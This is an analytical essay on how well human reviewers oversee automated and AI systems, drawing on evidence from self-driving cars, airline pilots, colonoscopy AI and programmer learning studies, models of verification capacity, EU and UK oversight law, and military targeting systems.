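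The volunteers found the commute less tiring but didn't keep the promise. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop and charge a phone. Waymo's chief executive later told reporters that test users had napped, put on makeup and used their phones (Arab News, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, 2017).

Waymo considered ways to keep drivers engaged, a challenge it calls "The Handoff Problem". It cites one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. At 65 mph, a car travels nearly 500 metres in 17 seconds. Waymo was also concerned that a driver who had regained control might not understand the traffic well enough to decide what to do. It chose to build cars that need no human driver, both because of these problems and so that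 people who can't drive could use the cars.

The account contains no figures on how many volunteers stopped paying attention or how often, and Waymo has a commercial interest in persuading people that cars shouldn't need drivers. Google's decision is more convincing than the anecdotes. It gave up a product that was close to working and took on a much harder engineering problem because it thought keeping people attentive might be just as hard.

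### Waymo's cars without a driver

Removing the driver makes sense only if the car is safe without one. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
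|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The published figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing only for chance. There were roughly 180 injury crashes of all kinds, compared with more than 1,000 expected, and chance matters little with numbers that large.

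Other uncertainties matter more. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because roughly 32% of them go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The comparison excludes motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car can beat it without being safer than a sober, attentive driver.

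The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large advantage when it independently studied about 50 million driverless miles from an earlier period, 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall, although their rate in Austin was higher. Waymo's own figures through June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a different type of crash over a longer period.

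These comparisons all measure software driving alone against people driving alone, so they don't show whether a person behind the wheel would make Waymo's cars safer. They do show that human backup isn't essential for a good average record on the streets where Waymo operates.

Waymo still relies on people for advice. *Fleet response*, a 2024 blog post by the company, explains that a car's software can request information from remote staff about a confusing situation, such as which lane is open around roadworks, while staying in control. The staff don't have to take the wheel in an emergency. When the car has slowed down or stopped, they have much more time to respond than a driver at 120 km/h. But remote advice doesn't protect against failures the software doesn't detect, because it won't request help.

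### Pilots and very reliable automation

Airline pilots supervise some of the most reliable automation in everyday use, and they provide the best evidence that people can do this job well. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that pilots use automation for 90% of flight time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, an audit by the transport department's inspector general. Airlines still have an excellent safety record, which would be unlikely if reliable automation always made its supervisors useless.

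A working group of FAA and industry experts, PARC/CAST (2013), studied accidents, incidents and observations of normal flights. Pilots had to manage an equipment malfunction on 20% of normal flights and faced adverse weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had originally programmed it into the flight computer. The group concluded that pilots regularly reduce risk and that the aviation system depends on them to do so.

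Pilots have also handled failures that no checklist covered. In 2008, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power at low height on its final approach to Heathrow, which had never happened before. The crew kept the aircraft under control and its wings level until it hit the ground. In 2009, the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 landed on the Hudson River after birds disabled both engines. The aircraft's software helped him by preventing the wings from losing lift as the aircraft slowed.

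*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), by the US pilots' union ALPA, tries to estimate how often pilots prevent disaster. It starts from 629,000 successful flights for every accident and counts a pilot intervention on 20% of them. It calculates that pilots intervened more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed. These figures are consistent only if human error contributes to about four in five accidents.

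This figure counts every malfunction as a potential accident, though most, such as a failed reading light, are not. But even if only one in 1,000 of these interventions prevented an accident, pilots would still have prevented 157 accidents for each one to which human error contributed.

A more serious difficulty is that much of what pilots deal with isn't a mistake by the automation. The autopilot may be working perfectly when a storm arrives, a part breaks or air traffic control changes its instructions. The faulty valve in the nuclear control room study was a similar problem. Pilots' interventions therefore show that people add a lot to a highly automated system, but they are weaker evidence that people notice when a reliable system makes a mistake with no obvious sign.

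Pilots have a mixed record of taking over in time. In over half of the accidents that PARC/CAST reviewed, investigators found that pilots were "out of the control loop" and unprepared to take over. In about a quarter, pilots were overconfident in the automation. These figures cover only accidents, so they don't measure how often pilots lose track of the automation on flights that end safely.

Pinnacle Airlines Flight 3701 crashed in Missouri in October 2004 after its crew set the autopilot to climb at a fixed vertical speed. An aircraft climbing in this mode can lose forward speed, because in thin air the engines may not have enough power to maintain both speeds. The autopilot took the aircraft up to 41,000 feet, where it was flying dangerously slowly. The NTSB called this "a misuse of automation". The autopilot was following the crew's instruction, and the crew failed to stop it in time.

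Pilots also get used to taking risks that usually turn out well. Airlines generally tell crews to abandon a landing if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise not properly set up on its final approach. Yet in the observations of normal flights, crews continued 97% of such approaches. They landed safely each time, although about one in ten of those landings broke some limit, such as touching down slightly too far along the runway. This resembles the normalization of deviance that Brandwine described.

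### What pilots have that most AI reviewers lack

Airlines select their pilots, train them for specific failures and test them regularly in simulators, whereas the owner of an online shop becomes the supervisor of an AI agent just by installing it. Even airline training has gaps. In a survey that PARC/CAST cites, 61% of pilots reported repeated difficulties with the flight computer in their first six months on a new type of aircraft, and only 25% said their training had prepared them adequately. Trainers also worried that pilots were losing manual flying skill, and that the standard test exercises had become too familiar to reveal the decline.

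An airliner has a second pilot who has the same training and is equally at risk in a crash. While one pilot flies, the other monitors and cross-checks. A pair can still miss things, as Swain and Guttmann's estimates suggest, but the second pilot can also take over the flying or the radio so that the first can work on the problem. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) reports on a NASA study that compared several crew arrangements and concluded that human adaptability was instrumental in recovering from abnormal situations. Most people who approve an AI agent's actions work alone, with no colleague to check their decisions or share the work.

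Pilots often have time to take over. At cruising altitude, there is usually no obstacle close ahead, and the crew can usually spend minutes on a checklist that engineers wrote for that failure. They have much less time close to the ground, as the crew approaching Heathrow did. A person reviewing an AI's work may have plenty of time in principle, since a refund or a contract can wait, but loses most of it if a manager expects hundreds of approvals a day. Reviewers also rarely have a checklist for a plausible but wrong answer.

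Finally, pilots' other duties keep them involved in the flight. They adjust the route, talk to controllers, watch the weather and reprogram the flight computer when plans change, so they have recent knowledge of what the aircraft is doing, which Bainbridge's idle plant operators lacked. Other work can distract a supervisor, as it did in the laboratory experiments on complacency, but most of a pilot's tasks concern the same aircraft as the automation. The shop's owner, by contrast, learns nothing about the next refund by packing parcels between approvals.

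## How the ability to check fades without practice

A reviewer can be alert and have plenty of time but still be unable to tell a bad output from a good one. Verification capacity is people's ability to detect a given type of error without the automated system's help. It varies by type of error, so the shop's owner might still recognise a duplicate refund but no longer be able to spot a forged receipt.

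Poor attention and lost ability both lead to missed errors. A simple way to tell them apart is to switch off the AI and ask reviewers to look carefully at cases with known answers. If they still miss the errors, shorter shifts and better alarms won't help. Bainbridge argued that operators who only monitor a plant lose the skill to run it, and researchers have since looked for similar losses among pilots, doctors and programmers.

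### What airline pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, with and without automation. They averaged almost 18,000 hours of experience, about three-quarters of it in aircraft with a flight computer that handles navigation.

The 16 pilots' manual flying skills had faded little, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and its steering guidance off. When they flew an arrival that way, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot.

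The pilots did much worse when they had to work out where they were and what came next. None practised navigating without the flight computer, and only one completed that part of the test without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.

The researchers also disabled the cockpit's failure warnings and made one altimeter give false readings. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Many didn't compare it with the other altimeters or diagnose the fault in time. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

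Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and they had not tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment can't show that automation caused the weaknesses. An older study they cite supports the general pattern. After four months without flying, pilots in that study had kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and recognise abnormal situations.

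Manual skill also needs some practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a test of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor of how well they flew an approach by hand than total experience was. It also cites a review that found that skill decays faster in mental tasks than in physical ones. This is a concern for people who review contracts, computer programs or refunds, because their work is almost entirely mental.

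### Doctors before and after AI

The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

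In about the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In a similar period afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The rate fell by about a fifth, and chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large.

The study was observational and compared earlier patients with later ones, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. They adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found an association between AI and the drop. Zhou (2025),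 in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks it likely that the patients still differed in other ways.

The detection rate with the AI switched on also raises doubts. Even with its help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. Either their searching had deteriorated by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

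Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, which would be a problem of attention. The researchers also argue against other changes over time as the cause of the drop, saying that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. The same reasoning makes a rapid loss of skill through AI less likely.

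Several doctors responded with letters to the journal, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), whose letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, has the same title as the study. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect was real.

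A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
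|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. This doesn't rule out a fall to about 23% among the experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

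Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested the Norwegian doctors after taking the AI away completely, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian doctors spent the whole final phase practising without AI, which could have ended a habit of waiting for the AI's marks or reversed a modest loss of skill.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial in *Endoscopy*, describes a three-year study at one centre by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas even improved. However, the research team included developers of the AI, and Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could mask a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in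 only one study, the Polish one.

### Skills that never form

Beginners who work with AI may never acquire the skill to check it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using a software library new to all of them. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

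Programmers who used the assistant scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that someone reviewing AI-written code needs most. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them unaided, which probably taught them how.

Results varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers left all the coding to it, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts, wrote the code themselves, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so more curious programmers may have learned more whichever approach they used.

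Shen and Tamkin's experiment lasted about an hour and measured learning, so it can't show how fast experts forget. It still matters for oversight because experienced reviewers eventually retire and companies need beginners to replace them. The experiment used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to impair learning more because agents require less thought from the user.

According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI improves people's immediate performance but leaves their later unaided ability unchanged or lower. The paper doesn't conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale. Researchers can measure learning in small experiments, but companies' records of AI use, which cover huge numbers of people, don't show what those people learn.

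### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

An organisation may have good reasons to let its people's skill decline. In Gan and Gan's model, people and an automated checker both look for errors in the same work, and the checker sometimes stops working. For example, programmers might review changes to a program with the help of software that scans for faults. The organisation's verification capacity K changes from one period to the next as follows:

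K (next period) = qK + u

Here q is the share of capacity that remains, and u is the capacity that new practice and training add. Practice slows the work, because people are slower than the automation they replace.

Gan and Gan measure capacity as d′², the square of the sensitivity d′ from signal detection theory, because the squares for independent sources of evidence can be added. The total is 0.25 for what untrained people would notice, plus K, plus the checker's own contribution. In their illustration, reviewers wrongly flag 5% of correct work.

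Suppose the organisation is deciding whether to keep K at 5.12 or let it fall to 0.48. With the weakest checker in the illustration, which contributes 2.25, the higher K raises detection from 53% to 87%. With the best checker, which contributes 16, it raises detection only from 99.3% to 99.9%. While the best checker is working, extra human skill prevents very few errors, so the organisation spends less on maintaining that skill.

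The table shows what each organisation in the illustration chooses to keep after a long spell without interruptions, and what happens when the checker then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
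| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

When the checker fails, the organisation with the best checker immediately starts rebuilding its people's skill. Within ten periods, the gap between this organisation and the one with the weakest checker shrinks from about 53 percentage points to 6.

The organisation still benefits from the better checker. In the simulation, the checker is unavailable 20% of the time. With the best checker, the organisation misses 41.3% of errors during these interruptions but under 1% otherwise, or 8.8% overall. With the weakest, it misses 23.0% during interruptions and 15.0% overall. The organisation also spends less on practice with the best checker, so its expected cost per period, starting from the same level of skill, is 0.701 in the model's units, compared with 1.835 with the weakest.

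In this model, nobody is complacent and the organisation bears all the harm from every error. An organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps less skill. With the middle checker, it detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for an organisation that bears all the harm.

The average does not show how dangerous the first few periods after a failure are. Gan and Gan assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, but a software change could disable the checker and introduce errors at the same time. An attacker could also wait for the checker to fail.

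Protecting against this needn't cancel the benefit of the better checker. If the organisation with the best checker had to keep enough skill to catch half the errors during any interruption, its expected cost would rise by about 15%, to 0.807, which is still less than half that of an organisation with the weakest checker.

Gan and Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and a period could be a week or a year. Their result also requires the checker and human skill to be substitutes. If a tool produces warnings that only an expert can interpret, a better tool could make expertise more valuable.

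### Why retraining can come too late

An organisation that plans to retrain its staff once the checker fails must rely on existing skill until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which the organisation needs a capacity of 1, loses 10% of its capacity each period and gets nothing from new training until four periods after the failure.

| Decision | Capacity if it starts at 1 | Capacity if it starts at 1.372 |
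|---|---|---|
| First, when the checker fails | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| Second | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Third | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Fourth | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The organisation has to make four decisions before the training counts, and it loses capacity three times between the first and the fourth, so it needs to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. Dividing by 0.9 a fourth time would give 1.524, which is more than necessary because the new training starts to contribute by the fifth decision.

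In general, if training takes L periods to add capacity, the organisation needs 1/q^(L−1) times the required capacity when the failure begins. With the same 10% loss and a lag of 12 periods, it would need about 3.2 times the required capacity. It needs less if trained people are already due to arrive, if checking by hand during the interruption keeps skills fresh, or if the interruption ends early.

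To use this calculation, an organisation has to know how much capacity it has, and good results with the AI running don't reveal that. To find out, it would have to test its reviewers without the AI and count both false alarms and missed errors. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases could distinguish reviewers who catch half the errors from those who catch 90%. It would be too small to detect the skill lost in a single period.

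### Who has to practise

Some professions have legal minimums for practice. In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to remain active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse specified abnormal events, using a simulator where needed.

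US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. This rule is easy to enforce, but a pilot can satisfy it while the flight computer does all the navigating, and navigation was the skill that had faded most in Casner and colleagues' test. In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the transport department's inspector general found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

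Most people who review an AI's work face no comparable requirement. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but, as Gan and Gan point out, it doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. A company can therefore train reviewers when it installs a system and never find out whether they could still do the job without it.

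### When people can let a skill go

People have handed many skills over to machines without harm. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that the Polish doctors' results may reflect "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to something else. For example, a doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths might take more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this shift with the use of calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent, impaired or misleading. They recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off.

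Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has another safe response. A second automated checker may be good enough, or outside experts may be able to arrive in time. The organisation may also be able to delay decisions or suspend the service, though an aircraft crew can't do this in flight. If the shop's fraud-detection software breaks down on Monday, the owner can hold all refunds until Wednesday. This will annoy customers, but the owner doesn't need to know how to spot a forged receipt.

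Reviewers can also flag work more readily during an interruption. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation with the best checker raises its initial detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6% if its reviewers flag 20% of correct work instead of 5%. Holding back all work until the checker returns is the extreme case of this approach.

All these responses depend on knowing that the checker has failed. A complete breakdown is obvious, but if the fraud-detection software keeps running and approves forged receipts, the owner has no reason to stop refunds. A second AI helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake. A company can look for such failures by regularly testing the checker on cases with known answers, but for tasks that depend on judgement, somebody has to be able to work out those answers. The company could let most of its reviewers lose that skill as long as a few specialists keep practising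 it.

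## Human sign-off in law, government and war

Suppose a city council uses an AI system to decide housing benefit claims, and an official has to approve every refusal. Of 10,000 refusals a year, 50 are mistakes, and the official catches five. The official's approval does little to prevent errors, but the council may have other reasons to require it. A family refused benefit wants somebody to be accountable for the decision and somebody to hear its side. The law may also allow only an official to refuse benefit.

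Legal research by Crootof and colleagues finds that a person may be there to correct an automated process, but also to justify its decisions, be accountable for them or slow it down. Crick (2026), a scientific adviser to the British government, cites this research in *Human rights in the loop*, a blog post written in a personal capacity.

### What survives a low catch rate

Lawful authority is the reason for human sign-off that depends least on the human catching mistakes. If the law allows only an official to refuse a benefit, the official's signature can make a refusal valid even if they rarely spot errors. But legislators usually give a power to an official because they want that official to use judgement. English courts can quash a decision if the official simply adopted someone else's conclusion, so signing without reading may not be enough.

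Someone can also answer for the council's decisions without checking any of them. The head of the benefits department chose the system, can find out how often it makes mistakes and can switch it off, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible for a year with too many errors. It is much less reasonable to blame an official who has 30 seconds per case and no power to slow down.

A right to be heard can work even if routine review doesn't. Suppose 100 families appeal, including 30 of the 45 wrongly refused families that the official missed. Then 30% of the decisions the appeals officer sees are wrong, compared with 0.5% in routine review, so careful checking is worthwhile. The families also point to the mistake and supply facts the system lacked, much as callers gave child-welfare screeners information missing from the risk score. If the officer reverses 24 of the 30 wrong refusals, appeals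 correct nearly five times as many errors as the routine check. But appeals don't help families who don't know they can appeal, and families don't appeal mistakes in their favour.

A hearing fails if whoever conducts it believes the computer over the person. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recall that faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office, which wasn't AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 local branch managers. The accused had the protections of a criminal court, but people accepted the software's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong. Accepting the figures meant believing that hundreds of branch managers had turned to theft and fraud.

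### What European law requires

When a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets that person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that under the British version an organisation may have to provide human review, and that this review also helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated".

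Under the second function, the special rules don't apply if an official takes a real part in each refusal, so the council may be tempted to add a reviewer just to avoid those rules and give them no time to review. Britain's revised rules, which took effect after Shoosmiths wrote in January 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful" human involvement. A signature without any review therefore doesn't count, but how much involvement is enough remains open to argument.

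The European Union's AI Act regulates the oversight itself. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and public benefits, as well as AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. Providers, who develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to enable the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

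- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems automatically or too much, which the law calls "automation bias";
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

Systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, are subject to a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation matters, since Swain and Guttmann assumed that a second person checking the same routine work would miss half of what the first had missed.

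Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have their own duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, and report serious incidents. They must also keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

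The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness has often failed as a remedy. In Victor and colleagues' track experiment, more than a quarter of drivers hit a stationary object even though they had been told about the car's limitations. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not expressly require anyone to measure one. A regulator could argue that nobody can show a system is "effectively" overseen without measuring the catch rate, but that argument is untested because the duties don't apply yet.

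The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, citing delays to the technical standards and to national authorities' preparations.

| High-risk system | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Used for listed purposes, such as hiring or benefits (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
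| Already on the market by then, intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Already on the market by then, for private users | Only if its design changes significantly |

A council that buys a benefits system now could therefore wait until August 2030 to comply, provided the design stays much the same. A private employer with an unchanged recruitment tool might never have to comply. The same regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff, so that organisations no longer have to ensure their staff understand AI well enough, but only to take measures to support that understanding.

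### What the UK committee asks of a reviewer

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. In a passage that Crick quotes, the committee found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. It wants the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer needs real permission to disagree and the practical power to act on that disagreement in the time available.

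The council's official would fail this test in several ways. An official who reads only the AI's summary of a claim isn't judging the claim independently of the AI. One with 30 seconds per case has no time to act on a doubt, and one whose manager complains about every reversal is formally allowed to reverse decisions but discouraged from doing so.

Independence may be the hardest of these to arrange. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound trial, doctors who had to commit to their own answer first, as the committee would want, still gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. A council could do better by giving officials the original documents, which contain evidence that doesn't come from the AI.

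The committee also recommended a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and prior approval for high-risk systems. The government had two months to respond. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government made no commitments by the deadline.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies. The policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, but Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do this reliably. As a result, Green argues, the policies legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms by making them seem safer than they are.

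In the council's case, voters might never accept software that cuts off benefits by itself and is sometimes wrong. They may accept the same software once the council promises that an official makes the final decision, even if the official changes so few decisions that the system is barely more accurate. When a family complains, the vendor can say that its product only gives advice, and the council can say that an official approved the decision.

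Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. At present the council can assert that an official will check the AI's recommendations, and critics have to prove afterwards that the official didn't. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting it. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process. To test its oversight, the council might give its officials several hundred old claims with known answers, attach the AI's recommendations, and count how many wrong refusals they caught and how many correct decisions they changed to wrong ones.

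Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), accepts that overseers are unreliable but wants AI oversight to be designed around that fact, just as democracies have long built institutions on the assumption that officials are fallible. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, also starts from the finding that oversight often fails to prevent harm, but argues that its quality depends largely on relationships among the people around the system. For example, an official who can phone the claimant's caseworker may catch mistakes that a redesigned screen would not reveal.

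These replies can fit with Green's proposal, because an agency could test officials who have such support just as it would test those who work alone. The child-welfare screeners challenge the proposal more directly, since they did resist wrong scores in real government work. They show that useful oversight is possible, but another agency would still have to find out whether its own officials can do as well.

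A more serious difficulty is that officials working without software also make mistakes and have biases, and agencies rarely have to prove that they don't. If the council's old process wrongly refused 300 families a year and the new one wrongly refuses 45, a long dispute over evidence would harm the families it was meant to protect. Green's test is fairer if the agency only has to compare the whole new process with the old one, not show that its reviewers catch nearly everything.

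### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human in the loop can end up protecting the machine's reputation. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system.

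One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light in the control room went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but its going out meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. Misled by this and other readings, they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted. Accounts of the accident focused on operator error. The official investigation found that the operators did make things worse, but it also blamed their training, the written procedures and the design of the control room.

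The Tempe crash fits Elish's argument less well. Prosecutors charged the car's operator with negligent homicide and found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, in 2023. Only the operator faced criminal blame, although Uber's missing safeguards had contributed to the crash. But the operator could probably have avoided it, or made it less severe, by watching the road. The operator may therefore have deserved some of the blame, but still received too much of it.

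Employees who approve an AI's work are in a similar position if nobody gives them the means to check it. Mitchell and colleagues observe that users are urged, in guidelines and on-screen messages, to "audit" and "double-check" an AI's output, but have almost none of the tools they would need to do so. The Joint Committee on Human Rights sees the same problem between companies. It found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often know less about the risks and are less able to prevent harm.

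This affects safety as well as fairness. A company that can blame its reviewer bears less of the loss when something goes wrong, so it has less reason to pay for a reviewer with enough time. Fear of punishment can't help a reviewer whose screen shows the wrong information, though it might be useful if it made reviewers more careful. It may also make them refuse anything unusual, which raises the wrong-override rate.

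### Approving targets in war

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which lets commanders decide where in the process that judgment belongs. Kahn (2025), a researcher on military AI, defends this approach in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, arguing that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can overload people already under stress.

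Kahn's best example is the F/A-18 fighter jet. When a catapult launches one from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the right angle and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft, and the Navy's manual requires the pilot to "remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely.

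This shows that responsibility doesn't require a person to control every action. But a launch is a narrow physical task with a known correct result, and the Navy can test it repeatedly. Deciding whether a building is a barracks or a school depends on facts that may have changed since someone last checked, so Kahn's example applies less to targeting.

The US Army and Navy have run a long comparison of two ways to have people oversee similar weapons. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which both track aircraft and missiles and guide interceptors towards them. Either system can fire by itself while a person watches, or wait for a person to approve.

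The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said that the Army's training relied on rote drills. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot misidentified allied aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was waiting for human approval, and a person approved the attack on a misidentified target. In a review, the Defense Science Board blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including the way the Army had chosen to operate the system.

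The Navy relied more on human judgment. Several trained sailors help identify each aircraft, and a 1991 manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from enemy might be faulty. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The crew was fighting Iranian boats at the time and expected an attack.

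Two disasters can't show which approach is safer, because neither count includes the harm that operators prevented and the two services faced different threats. They do show that people under pressure can make opposite mistakes. The Patriot crews trusted a system that was wrong, and more scepticism might have saved the allied aircraft. It would not have saved the airliner, because the *Vincennes* crew failed to take in correct data from their system.

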